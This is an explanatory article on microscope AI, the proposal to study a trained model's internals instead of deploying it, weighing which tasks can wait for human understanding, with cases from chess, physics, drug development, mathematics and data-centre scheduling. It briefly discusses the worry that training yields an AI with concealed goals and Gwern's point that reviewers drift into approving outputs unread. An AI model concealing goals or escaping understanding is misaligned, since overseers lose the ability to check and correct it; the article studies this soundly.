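# Microscope AI and tasks that cannot wait for human understanding

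## Microscope AI and the test of whether a task can wait

Microscope AI is a proposal for using what a powerful AI model has learned without deploying the model to answer customers, steer machines or spend money. Developers train a neural network on a large body of data. Researchers then examine the network's inner workings to find out what it has learned from that data, and people act on the findings. The proposal depends on interpretability, the study of how networks work internally, which is a young field and would have to get much better.

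Microscope AI is appealing because it is safer than an AI agent, meaning a system that takes actions itself over many steps. An agent can do harm by taking the wrong actions, while a model that people only examine has far fewer ways to go wrong. But microscope AI is slower, because what the model has learned is of no use until a person understands it. For plenty of work, the delay matters little. A geologist who wants to know where copper deposits form can spend a month studying what a model has found, because the copper will still be there. Other problems will have been resolved, well or badly, before anyone could understand what the model has learned. Whether microscope AI could replace AI agents depends a good deal on how many important problems can't wait that long.

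### Training a model in order to read it

The idea developed around Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher who led a team at OpenAI in 2019, and Nick Cammarata named it. Evan Hubinger (2019) described it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* after long exchanges with Olah, and cautioned that the text was his own interpretation of Olah's beliefs. In microscope AI, people first train a predictive model, a network trained only to guess parts of the data it has not seen, such as the next word of a text. They then inspect the network with interpretability tools to work out what it learned, and use those insights to inform whatever actions they want to take in the world.

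The recipe assumes that a good predictor contains knowledge worth having. A network that forecasts the weather well from past readings has to represent, in its millions of numbers, the regularities that make weather predictable. A person who could read those numbers would learn some meteorology. Olah compared this to using a telescope, where an astronomer learns a little about the instrument and a great deal about the stars.

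Olah liked to use Google Translate to show how microscope AI differs from oracles, tools and agents. Someone who enters a Finnish sentence to get an English translation is using the program as an oracle or a tool, and all the value lies in the output. The microscope version would be an interface that exposed the linguistic knowledge implicit in the translation model, so that a linguist could look up what the network has learned about Finnish case endings, for example, and add it to a grammar. Learning Finnish this way takes longer than getting a translation, which takes a second but teaches the user no Finnish. An agent built on the same network would also act, for example by writing to a Finnish supplier, negotiating the price and placing the order.

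People often use the phrase "human in the loop" for both the oracle and the microscope. A person who reads an oracle's answer and carries it out is in the loop, but may not know why the answer is right. With a microscope, the person has nothing to act on until they understand the reasons.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, turned the idea into a two-step procedure with a safeguard. Developers first train the predictor and use interpretability tools to verify that it is not performing any optimisation, meaning that it is not searching for actions or plans that would bring about some goal. If it is, they halt. People then use the same tools to understand what the model learned about the data, and let that understanding guide their decisions. The check for optimisation is meant to address a long-standing worry that training might produce an advanced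 AI with goals of its own that it conceals from its developers. Hubinger is not sure that the check can work, because a world model that can tell its users the best action for a given agent in a given situation probably has to run some optimisation, and such answers are among the things people would most want from it.

Hubinger writes in the 2019 account that insights from the model may inform action "either with a human in the loop or in some automated way". The proposal therefore doesn't require a person to be involved at the moment of action, as long as the model itself isn't the one acting. It would allow ordinary software that people wrote using what they had learned from the model. In 2020 Hubinger also allowed that microscope AI might give people the knowledge to build other systems for jobs they are too slow to do themselves.

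Microscope AI exists on a small scale. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of research that tries to explain neural networks by their internal mechanisms, defines microscope AI in nearly the same terms as Hubinger and lists examples. In one, researchers extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game-playing program, and taught them to top grandmasters. In another, researchers analysed an image-reading network and found previously unknown features of immune cells' shape that help predict which proteins the cells produce. The chess case does not exactly follow Hubinger's method, because DeepMind trained AlphaZero to play chess, not just to predict it. It suggests that microscope AI is a way of using a trained model, and that people can use it on models built to act.

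Most scientists cannot do any of this yet. The work takes skill in machine learning and interpretability, and enough knowledge of the subject to recognise a significant new pattern. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* describes that combination as rare in many fields. It may become less rare as interpretability becomes more automated.

### Performance competitiveness

Hubinger's 2020 paper compares eleven proposals for building advanced AI safely, judging each on whether it is safe and whether anyone would have reason to use it. Hubinger divides the second question into two. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use the training procedure without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system, if the proposal worked, would do what people want advanced AI to do, such as fill the economic niches they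 hope artificial general intelligence will fill. A proposal can be perfectly safe and still fail on performance competitiveness. The extreme case in the paper is the proposal to do nothing, which creates no danger of its own but also doesn't change what would have happened anyway.

He calls performance competitiveness perhaps the biggest uncertainty about microscope AI, since the proposal gives up agents altogether, and he assesses it by type of task. Where a job requires a small number of high-quality decisions, as with chief executives and AI researchers, keeping a human in the loop is likely to cost fairly little, and improving that human's understanding might be enough. There might even be a market premium on human decision-makers if other people find them easier to negotiate with. Microscope AI is unlikely to provide very fine motor control, and it would not help with low-level decisions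 so numerous that hiring people to make them is too expensive.

Those two failures have different causes. People can make a mass of small decisions, but employing enough of them is expensive. A person who needs thirty seconds to judge whether a payment looks fraudulent can judge 960 payments in an eight-hour day without a break, so a bank with a million payments to judge each day would need more than a thousand people on shift. The bank could hire them, and the wage bill would be smaller if there were fewer decisions and easier to justify if the stakes were higher. Hiring more people does not help with motor control, because the problem is reaction time. A robot hand that is losing its grip on a glass has to correct itself within a fraction of a second, and a thousand extra people watching the hand would not make any of them fast enough.

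Hubinger's division between few decisions and many leaves out urgency. A single, momentous decision can also be urgent, such as whether to evacuate a building in the next ten minutes. His criterion would count this as a cheap case, because almost any organisation could afford a very good person to make one decision. But that person might not be able to get the relevant knowledge out of a model and understand it in ten minutes. That depends on time rather than cost, so it needs a separate test.

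According to Hubinger's 2019 account, Olah agreed that microscope AI was unlikely to be competitive. He was mostly betting on other uses of interpretability, such as auditing a model before its release, but he had some hope for microscope AI if the leading group of developers was well ahead of the next.

### The timing test

The test for each of the cases that follow, from drug discovery to competition between AI developers, is a simple model made for this reference; none of the works named here proposes it. It compares two lengths of time. The deadline, D, runs from the moment a problem appears to the moment a response no longer helps. The response time, T, is what people need to get from a trained model to a deed:

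T = extraction + understanding + decision and action

Extraction means getting the relevant knowledge out of the network in a readable form. Understanding means that a person follows that knowledge, checks it against what she already knows, and works out what it implies for the problem. Someone then makes a decision, and a person or system carries it out. In live use of a microscope, this whole sequence starts when the problem does, so it works if T is at most D.

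There is no good general figure for the first two terms, but there is one for a related task. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the company's researchers traced the internal steps by which its model Claude arrived at short replies. Even with the best tools available in the spring of 2025, understanding the circuits they found took a few hours of human effort on prompts of only tens of words, and the method captured only a fraction of the computation. This gives a sense of scale, but it is the time needed to explain one small piece of behaviour. Learning something new about the world from a model might take less time, if the researchers know where to look, or much more.

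The tools have improved since then, but in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still describe an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. They see a risk that the gap will widen as models grow.

Hubinger reports two of Olah's opinions that bear on the understanding term. Olah thought that researchers could in principle turn a neural network into code that people can follow, but that the code might be as large as the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, which has tens of millions of lines. A faithful translation of that size would be very valuable to a research institute, but nobody would read it in an emergency. Olah also guessed that models would get easier to interpret as they approached human-level performance, then harder again some way beyond it, when their concepts would still be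 crisp but alien to people. That was a hypothesis from 2019, and Hubinger thought that overseers with AI assistance might avoid the later difficulty. If the hypothesis does hold, understanding will take longest in the areas where a model knows the most that people do not.

Even if T is longer than D, people may still have a preset response, which is a fast automatic rule or program that they designed and understood before the event it answers. A fire sprinkler is one example. People worked out in advance how fires grow, what temperature a burning room reaches and how much water it takes, so nobody in the building has to understand combustion during a fire. The work behind the slow terms of T is done before the event, and only the device's running time counts against D.

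This works only if people could have had the knowledge before the event, which is a demanding condition. Somebody has to foresee the kind of event, the training data has to contain something from which a model could learn about it, and the program has to detect the event when it happens. If people need to know details that exist only once the trouble has begun, they cannot extract that knowledge beforehand.

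Unlike a fire, an opponent studies the defences it faces and can change its method. Suppose it switches to a new method every A days, and the defenders' update time, which they need to notice that the preset response has stopped working, learn what they need to know and replace it, is U days. If U is less than A, the defence is out of date for U days after each switch and works for the remaining A − U, so it is out of date about U/A of the time. If U exceeds A, the defence is always out of date, because the opponent has dropped each method by the time the response to it is ready.

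If U is 10 days, defenders facing an opponent who changes method every 30 days are exposed for 10 of every 30 days, or a third of the time. Against an opponent who changes every 5 days, they never catch up. When they finish their answer to the day 0 method on day 10, the opponent has already changed methods on day 5 and is changing again. To reduce their exposure to a third of the time against this faster opponent, they would have to cut U to 40 hours.

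The formula is crude, and in several respects too pessimistic. Real opponents don't switch methods at fixed intervals. If the opponent is equally likely to switch at any moment, with A days between switches on average, the share becomes 1 − e^(−U/A), which is 28% and 86% in the two examples instead of 33% and 100%. The second figure is below 100% because the opponent sometimes keeps a method long enough for the defenders to catch up. An opponent might also keep a method for as long as it works and look for another only when the defenders have blocked it. If the search takes B days, the defence is out of date for U/(U + B) of the time, or two thirds when U is 10 and B is 5. Defenders who find a response to a whole family of methods at once effectively increase A.

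The formula understates the risk in one respect. It counts days, but harm is not spread evenly across them, and an opponent who can do all the damage in an afternoon needs the defence to be out of date only once.

Real deadlines are also less sharp than the model's. Help that arrives after D is often still worth something, though less, and people seldom know T or D exactly while the problem is going on. The comparison is most useful when T and D differ by a factor of ten or a thousand, because the answer then doesn't depend on exactly where the deadline is set.

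### Amdahl's law and the human share

Better interpretability tools would shorten T, but only the part of T that they touch. The general rule here is Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 in connection with machines that have several processors. Suppose that some improvement makes a share p of a job run s times faster and leaves the rest alone. The job as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

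1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows without limit, the time taken by the improved part approaches zero and the overall speedup factor approaches 1/(1 − p). The share of the job left unimproved therefore limits the speedup of the whole, however fast the rest becomes.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay against relying on AI systems that only inform human decisions, Gwern applies the law to human overseers. His example is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within tiny fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half of the delay in each decision, speeding up everything else can at most double the pace, and a firm that trades at half the speed its rivals can reach has a crippling disadvantage. (The essay also gives a rule of thumb that removing a step which takes 10% of the time raises output by at most 10%. The correct limit is about 11%.) Gwern argues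 that no profitable high-frequency trading firm could have many people in its decision loops. He thinks this is one reason staff at the trading firm Knight Capital struggled to work out what had gone wrong with its software before the losses mounted.

Electric's *Amdahl's law for AI agents* (2026), a post on a software vendor's blog, applies the same arithmetic to office work in which AI agents do the tasks and people answer questions, review and approve. If people account for 40% of the time, the work can never go more than 2.5 times as fast; at 20% the limit is five times, and at 5% it is twenty. These figures are illustrations, not measurements of any workplace. The post also points out that the human share of a workflow can shrink, for example because a better model needs less clarification, whereas the serial part of a computer program in Amdahl's original setting is fixed.

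Suppose that with microscope AI, extraction takes eight hours, understanding takes three, and decision and action take one, so T is twelve hours. If new tools made extraction instantaneous, T would drop to four hours, a threefold speedup, and better extraction tools could not reduce it further. People could then meet a six-hour deadline that they would have missed before, but they would still miss a one-minute deadline. Amdahl's law limits how many times faster people can get, but whether that speedup is enough depends on the original T and the deadline.

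The human part of T has meanwhile gone from a third of the total to all of it. Gwern concludes that the better the AI gets, the greater the economic gain from replacing the human, even with something inferior in other respects. In the example above, an impatient manager would trace most of the delay to slow software before the invention, but all of it to her colleagues afterwards.

Cutting the human share by checking less carefully defeats the purpose. As Gwern also observes, people check a tool's answers less the more they use and trust it, until they carry out its recommendations without thinking. A reviewer who spent an hour on each recommendation in January and spends ten seconds in December has greatly shortened T, but he no longer understands the recommendations. The model is then in deployment, in the sense that its outputs have effects without a person first understanding the reasons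 for them, even if the reviewer still signs off on them.

### Delay from understanding and delay from everything else

A long response time does not by itself count against microscope AI, because much of the delay usually has nothing to do with human understanding. Officials have to authorise a step, engineers have to test a part, and a factory has to make and deliver it. This takes as long for someone who follows an AI agent's instructions as for someone who has studied the reasons.

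We can separate the delay caused by microscope AI from other delay by imagining that a deployed model had given the right answer at once, without explanation, and that people had acted on it. Any delay that remains has other causes. Suppose extraction and understanding take 5 days and everything else takes 60. Microscope AI and a deployed model would both meet a 90-day deadline and miss a 30-day one, so requiring understanding first changes the outcome only if the deadline falls between 60 and 65 days. If extraction and understanding take 60 days and everything else takes 5, that range runs from 5 to 65 days, and many deadlines could fall within it.

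In another essay, *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, Gwern considers what use a chamber from an anime series would be, if a person could live through a long stretch of time inside it while little passed outside. He concludes that it would be surprisingly little use. The penalties for the person inside are severe, and a scientist would also face the kind of constraint Amdahl's law describes, since unlimited time to think does not speed up the parts of the work that are not thinking. But he holds that most of the chamber's drawbacks would not apply to an emulated brain, or could be reduced, so an emulated brain could put extra speed to good use. Amdahl's law is consistent with both conclusions, because the benefit in each case depends on how much of the time is spent thinking.

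Delay from authorisation can be hard to tell from delay from understanding, because in both cases someone has not yet said yes. A chairman might take two days to sign because his committee meets on Thursdays, which is delay from authorisation, or because he will not sign until he follows the argument, which is delay from understanding. An institution can remove the first kind without any AI by giving someone authority in advance, but microscope AI requires the second.

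People test a thing partly because they do not fully know how it works, so knowledge from a microscope might also shorten the tests, or at least show testers where to look. An answer without reasons might need more testing than an answer with them, which would use up some of the time saved by skipping the understanding. How often this happens is an empirical matter and surely varies by field, but the imaginary comparison above holds testing constant and so somewhat favors the agent. Physical work is the simplest case, because concrete takes the same time to set with either approach.

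### Three ways to meet a short deadline

Where understanding really is what makes a response late, people can do one of three things about it.

People can prepare in advance for tasks that cannot wait. With a sprinkler, all the preparation goes into a device, but it can also go into a person. A pilot who practised for an engine failure in a simulator months earlier does not have to work out the aerodynamics when an engine fails. She only has to recognise the situation and act. Chess is a mixed example. When humans and programs began playing as teams, the human chose most of the moves. According to Gwern, the human contribution has since dwindled largely to preparing the program's opening moves before the game. People now do their thinking beforehand, and the program plays on its own once the game starts.

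They can extend the deadline by changing the situation so that a response remains useful for longer. A town with a week's water in its tower has days to fix a broken pump instead of hours. A stock exchange that halts trading after a steep fall gives brokers time to find out what happened. Such arrangements usually have to be in place before the trouble starts, and they have drawbacks, such as idle stock, lost business or annoyed customers. Their main advantage is that nobody has to foresee the particular problem. The tower helps with a broken pump, a burst pipe or a strike, which is a wider range of problems than a preset response can usually handle.

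A third option is to deploy a model and let its outputs take effect before anyone understands the reasons for them. This can meet deadlines that the other two cannot, but for that task it gives up what microscope AI was meant to secure. How much that matters depends on what the model can affect and whether people can undo what it does. Gwern argues more broadly that competition will push people towards agents whether or not a deadline forces them to. That argument is about incentives, and a person could accept it while thinking that very few tasks strictly require an agent.

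A task's urgency therefore counts against microscope AI only if three conditions hold. First, people could not have learned enough beforehand, or their preset response goes out of date faster than they can replace it. Second, they cannot extend the deadline, or doing so would not be worthwhile. Third, a deployed model would have met the deadline while relying on the same officials, laboratories and lorries.

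## Scientific discovery, where experiments set the pace

Basic science looks like the easiest case for microscope AI because its deadlines are distant or absent. Atomic nuclei and copper deposits do not change while people study them. Microscope AI could still fail here if people could not extract new knowledge from a model, or if the months they spent studying it delayed something urgent, such as a medicine.

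### Learning from a chess program, a physics model and a blood test

Chess provides a fairly clean test of whether people can learn something new from a network's internals. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for patterns that corresponded to plans in the numbers AlphaZero computes when it evaluates a position. They kept a pattern only if it contained information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones, and if a second AI agent chose better moves after studying positions that illustrated it. The remaining patterns had no names, so the researchers turned each one into a set of puzzles, with AlphaZero's preferred move as the solution.

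Four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700, first solved puzzles unaided. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations beside them, and tried new puzzles built on the same concepts. All four improved, by 6 to 42 percentage points. But each player saw only 36 or 48 puzzles in total, and the percentages fit sets of 12 or 16 per stage. If that is right, the four players together went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24, and the smallest individual gain was a single puzzle. Answers counted as correct only if they matched AlphaZero's move. There was also no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's help, so some of the gain may have come from warming up or from easier puzzles.

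The players' comments, which are at least as informative as their scores, suggest that a person can grasp an idea some time before trusting it. One player could explain what AlphaZero's plan achieved but still called its key pawn advance "not natural". In the final stage, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a more familiar one.

In nuclear physics the researchers already had an answer to compare with. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *From Neurons to Neutrons*, trained networks on data about 3,363 nuclei. From the number of protons and neutrons alone, a network had to predict properties such as the binding energy, which is the energy it would take to pull the nucleus apart. When the researchers plotted how the network represented those numbers internally, they found a helix. Physicists have had an approximate formula for binding energy since 1935:

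E = a_V·A − a_S·A^(2/3) − a_C·(Z² − Z)/A^(1/3) − a_A·(N − Z)²/A + δ

Here Z is the number of protons, N the number of neutrons and A their sum. The four constants come from fitting the formula to measurements, and δ corrects for pairing. The first term makes the energy grow with the size of the nucleus, and the fourth reduces it when protons and neutrons are out of balance. When the researchers stretched the helix lengthwise, the network's predictions shifted much as if the first term had changed. They link the effect of widening the helix, more tentatively, to the fourth term.

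Plots of this kind can show waves that are not in the data, so the researchers checked that a network kept most of its accuracy when they removed all but a few dimensions of its representation. They also trained networks on numbers generated by the formula and saw a similar helix. The method therefore recovered real physics, but people already knew it, and the formula helped the researchers see what the helix meant. In a field without such a formula, understanding would probably take much longer.

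The medical case came closer to a discovery. In the post *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, the interpretability company Goodfire describes its own work on a model called Pleiades. The neuroscience company Prima Mente trained Pleiades on human DNA and used it to detect Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in blood. Goodfire's researchers expected the model to rely mainly on methylation, a chemical marking of DNA that earlier work had tied to the disease. Instead, they found that nine internal features accounted for most of its performance, and all nine tracked fragment length.

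They then built a much simpler classifier that people can read, using 11 measurements of fragment length out of 2,478 candidates. They developed it on 81 people and tested it on 25 from a separate study, where it scored 0.78. This score is the chance that the classifier ranks a random patient above a random healthy person, so guessing would score 0.5. A classifier using only methylation scored 0.55. With so few people, the 95% intervals are very wide, 0.56 to 0.95 for fragment length and 0.29 to 0.79 for methylation, and they overlap. Goodfire also warns that fragment length might reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease, which only experiments can settle.

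According to Goodfire's marketing material, Prima Mente could not validate specific biomarkers in the laboratory, or move towards approval by the US Food and Drug Administration, until it had narrowed down a huge number of possible signals. If so, the time spent on understanding was a step towards the experiments, because without it the laboratory would have had too much to test.

### From a model's insight to an approved drug

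Suppose a model's internals point to a protein that nobody had connected with a disease, and a company decides to develop a drug against it. Paul, Mytelka and colleagues (2010) give typical durations for each stage of drug development in *How to improve R&D productivity*, based on industry benchmarks and data from their employer, Eli Lilly. The timeline below uses their figures and adds an assumed three months at the start for people to understand the model's insight.

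| Stage | Work | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | People study the insight and decide to pursue it | 3 (assumed) |
| Target to hit | Chemists find molecules that act on the protein | 12 |
| Hit to lead | They pick out the promising ones | 18 |
| Lead optimisation | They improve potency and safety | 24 |
| Preclinical | Researchers test the drug in animals and cells | 12 |
| Phase I | Doctors test safety in a small group of people | 18 |
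| Phase II | They test whether it works in patients | 30 |
| Phase III | They confirm this in a large trial | 30 |
| Submission to launch | Regulators review the evidence | 18 |
| Total | | 165 |

If understanding took one day instead of three months, the total would fall by 1.8%, from 165 months to 162. A deployed model that identified the right protein without explanation would save no more time than that, because the resulting drug would need the same chemistry and the same trials. The figures are old and describe an ordinary programme. In an emergency, companies and regulators can overlap the stages, as they did for vaccines in 2020.

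People might also need to go back to the model more than once. If they stopped to study it for three months before each of the eight later stages, the studying would take 24 months out of 186, or 13%. That assumption is pessimistic, since they could do much of the studying while a trial was running.

Understanding might also affect whether the drug succeeds. In Paul and colleagues' figures, 54% of drugs get through Phase I, 34% through Phase II, 70% through Phase III and 91% through regulatory review, so about 12% of those that enter human trials reach the market. Phase II is where most ideas about a disease turn out to be wrong. If better knowledge of the disease raised the Phase II rate to 50%, the overall chance would rise to 17%, and a company would need to test about six drugs in humans for each success, instead of between eight and nine. A deployed model might pick equally good targets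 without explaining them, so not all of this gain would come from human understanding. But understanding gives people a chance to catch the model's mistakes, such as relying on a signal that comes from the way a clinic stored its blood samples.

### What faster thinking cannot speed up

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes the general argument in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Economists ask how much output one more worker adds when the land and machinery stay the same, and he thinks people should ask the same about intelligence. In biology, extra intelligence soon runs into other limits. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, however clever the scientist, and many experiments cannot start until an earlier one has finished. Data may also be missing, and rules limit what researchers may do to people.

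Amodei nevertheless thinks powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10, partly because it would find ways around such limits over time, for instance by designing better experiments. He also argues that a small number of discoveries drive much of the progress in biology, and that people could have made many of them years earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

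The CRISPR example shows a weakness in the drug timeline, which starts only once somebody has had the insight. If nobody notices a connection for 25 years, human understanding was the slow step, and comparing a day with three months leaves that delay out. Microscope AI could help a great deal here if the model had made the connection and people could find it. But Amodei's forecast of a tenfold speedup is for AI systems that design and direct experiments themselves, not for models that people only study.

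His scenario would also make the time spent on understanding matter more, as Amdahl's law implies. If every stage after the first ran ten times faster, development would take about 16 months, and adding three months of study would take up 16% of the new total instead of 1.8%.

Automated laboratories are beginning to speed up some of this work. *Flow-driven data intensification to accelerate autonomous inorganic materials discovery* (Delgado-Licona et al., 2025) describes a robotic system for making quantum dots, which are tiny semiconductor crystals. Earlier versions mixed the chemicals, waited up to an hour for the reaction to finish, and then measured the result. The new one changes the mixture continuously and takes a measurement every half second, which gives at least ten times as much data in the same time.

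More experiments do not always mean more knowledge. Szymanski and colleagues reported in 2023 that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, checked the results by hand and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. In their view, the automatic analysis of X-ray measurements was unreliable, and many of the supposedly new materials were probably already known. The dispute over what A-Lab had made went on for months.

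In drug development, automation can help mostly before the human trials. The four laboratory stages in the table take 66 months. Halving them would save 33 months, eleven times as much as removing the study period would. The human trials and the review would still take 96 months, because automation cannot make a slow disease progress faster.

These calculations all cover a single drug. If a model contained 10,000 good leads and a hundred teams each needed three months to understand one lead, the teams would get through 400 a year and finish in 25 years. As long as laboratories and hospitals can test fewer than 400 new leads a year, waiting for people to understand the leads adds no delay. In fields that need no physical tests, that wait becomes the main delay.

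### Mathematics, where reading is the slow step

That has already happened in mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 mathematical problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), an average solution took about as much computing as three hours of reasoning by the company's public models, and mathematicians will probably need years to work out what the breakthroughs are. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and has not disclosed which ones the model failed to solve.

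Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error broke an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* adds that the company revised 14 more. At the end of November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be right or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

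Computers are getting good at checking proofs, which is different from understanding them. A formal proof, usually written in a language called Lean, has steps small enough for a program to verify. At the release, 127 of the 372 problems came with a formal proof. Infobae later put the figure at about 42% of the main results, based on OpenAI's repository, though the two counts may not measure the same thing. *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's running column on AI and mathematics, describes how quickly ordinary proofs can now be translated into formal ones. In September, Anthropic's agents took 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and in November the company said they could do it in 30 hours.

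A machine can even certify a theorem whose proof no single person has fully grasped. One example is the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, whose proof takes up tens of thousands of pages. The start-up Axiom Math formalised it in autumn 2026 and, by its own count, found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable.

A formal proof establishes only what its code states, so someone has to check that the code states what the mathematicians meant. OpenAI's model took 88 hours to produce its solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, and formalisation and verification took another 17 hours. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the Lean proof did not match the argument in the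 written paper. Hansen thinks the code probably contains a valid solution, but a different one from the paper's. Two months after the release, mathematicians were still trying to follow the proof.

How long it takes to understand one of these proofs depends on the proof and the reader. In *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)*, Bañuelos (2026) describes how Constantin Kogler, a young mathematician in Princeton, and a colleague worked through a proof of a conjecture in Kogler's field by GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model. They spent ten days understanding the proof and rewriting it as fast as they could. OpenAI then published its own proof of the conjecture four hours before Kogler posted his paper. Some readers cannot understand a proof at all. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a senior mathematician who tried to read the paper on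 one of his favourite problems says that, as a journal editor, he would have put it in the bin.

Strictly speaking, none of this is microscope AI, because the manuscripts are a model's output. But unlike most outputs, a proof contains the reasons for its conclusion. Reading a proof is much like studying knowledge extracted from a network, but easier, because the proof is written in words and symbols meant for people.

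Whether a deployed model would have an advantage in mathematics depends on what people want from a theorem. An engineer who needs a faster algorithm could use one with a formal guarantee without reading the proof, so waiting until she understood it would only delay her. Most mathematicians want the explanation itself, and they don't have that until they understand the proof, however quickly a model produces it. After the Navier-Stokes announcement, 28 Fields medalists warned in an open letter that AI companies might close off lines of inquiry without producing any understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues have since signed it.

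### The cost of waiting

In medicine, a three-month delay to a drug that would prevent 40,000 deaths a year means 10,000 more deaths, even though three months is under 2% of the time the drug takes to develop. Better odds of success could easily outweigh this serious harm. Suppose the drug would be useful for twenty years, until something better replaced it on a fixed date. A three-month delay would then lose one eightieth of its benefit. If understanding raised the chance of success from 11.7% to anything above about 11.85%, patients as a whole would gain on average, although those who fell ill during the extra three months would not.

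The company could also avoid most of the delay by starting laboratory work at once while it studied the model's reasons. It would have 66 months to understand why the protein mattered before the first volunteer took the drug. This relaxes the rule that people must understand a model's findings before acting on them. But for ordinary drug molecules in a well-run laboratory, the most likely harm is some wasted money, and the company could still require that understanding before it gave the drug to anyone. A laboratory that worked with dangerous viruses would have much more reason to follow the rule from the start.

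The chess players lost little by waiting, unless they had a tournament coming up. In nuclear physics, waiting mostly delays later work. That delay could matter a great deal if a reactor design depended on the result, though building the reactor would take years anyway.

In mathematics, the harm is to careers. Credit goes to whoever publishes first, and Bañuelos describes young researchers who cannot tell whether their problem is already solved or might reopen if somebody finds a mistake. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University who is in a dispute with OpenAI over the Navier-Stokes solution, says the release has undermined their research programmes. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, compares the effect to a film spoiler, since nobody can explore a problem in the same way after learning that a solution exists.

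These researchers would have been better off if OpenAI had waited until somebody understood the results, though waiting in secret also causes problems. In October the company said that its model had proved part of another famous problem, the existence of the Yang-Mills theory that underlies particle physics. It is withholding the 1,147-page proof while five physicists, who want to be convinced that it is correct before releasing it, decide what to do with it. Until then, anyone else working on the problem has to decide whether to carry on without knowing if the proof is right.

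## Slowly gained knowledge run as fast ordinary software

Some tasks cannot wait for human understanding. A data centre has to assign each new computing job to a machine almost at once, and the pilots of two aircraft on a collision course may have half a minute to act. Hubinger replies that microscope AI might give people the knowledge to safely build other systems that could do such tasks. People would put what they had learned into a preset response.

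This works only if people can get useful knowledge out of a trained network and software built on that knowledge performs well enough to be worth running. The evidence for the second condition is much better than for the first. Hubinger also doesn't specify what the other systems would be. If people used their new knowledge to train another neural network and let it act, they would again be deploying a model. So the reply is strongest when the new system is ordinary software that people can read, or at least check thoroughly.

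### A scheduling rule for Google's data centres

Google's data centres use a program called Borg to assign computing jobs to machines. Each job needs processor capacity and memory, so a machine that has run out of memory cannot take another job even if most of its processors are idle. Engineers call those idle processors stranded. Jobs arrive too fast for people to place them by hand, so Borg uses a formula to help rank the machines that could take each one.

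The company found a better formula with AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write programs and other software tests them. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), describes the cycle. Two of Google's Gemini models, a fast one for variety and a stronger one for quality, receive earlier programs in a prompt and suggest new versions. Automatic tests run and score each version. A database stores the results and supplies programs for the next prompt. It keeps a range of approaches as well as the best scorers, so that the search does not narrow to one idea too early.

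For Borg, the search started from the formula already in use. According to the technical paper, also called *AlphaEvolve*, a simulator of Google's data centres scored each candidate on snapshots of past workloads. Engineers then tested the new formula on recent workloads that had played no part in the search, found that it beat the old one, and introduced it everywhere. The formula is short:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

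Here c is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. The machine with the highest score ranks first. The last two terms add up to 2 when c and m are equal, and their sum grows as c and m move further apart.

Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. One machine has 4 processors and 16 gigabytes free, so c and m are both 0.5 and the score is −3. Another has 20 processors and 10 gigabytes free, so c is 0.1, m is 0.8 and the score is about −9. Borg would favour the first machine. On the second, the job would leave 18 processors free but only 2 gigabytes of memory.

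A programmer can work this out in a few minutes. She might also notice that if two machines have the same balance of free resources, the emptier one scores higher, which is not obviously a good idea. The evidence for scoring machines this way comes from the simulator, so people understand what the formula does better than why it beats the alternatives. That is probably enough here, because the formula only ranks machines that Borg has already found able to run the job, and a poor ranking mostly wastes capacity.

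According to Google's own measurements, the formula recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. By May 2025 it had been in use for more than a year. The engineers had also considered deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error, to place jobs. They chose the code because it performed better on this task and was easier to understand, debug, predict and install.

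People can also make a neural scheduler readable after training it. *Interpretable Modeling of Deep Reinforcement Learning Driven Scheduling* (2024) describes training a decision tree, a branching series of simple questions, to imitate a neural network that schedules jobs on a computing cluster. The tree also helped the researchers see how to improve the rewards used to train the network.

Both cases support only the second part of Hubinger's reply, that readable software can do a fast job well once people have it. Neither is microscope AI, because no one examined the models' internals to find out what they had learned. Google's engineers used a scheduling program that Gemini had written, and the decision tree copied a network's choices.

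### Getting a program out of a network

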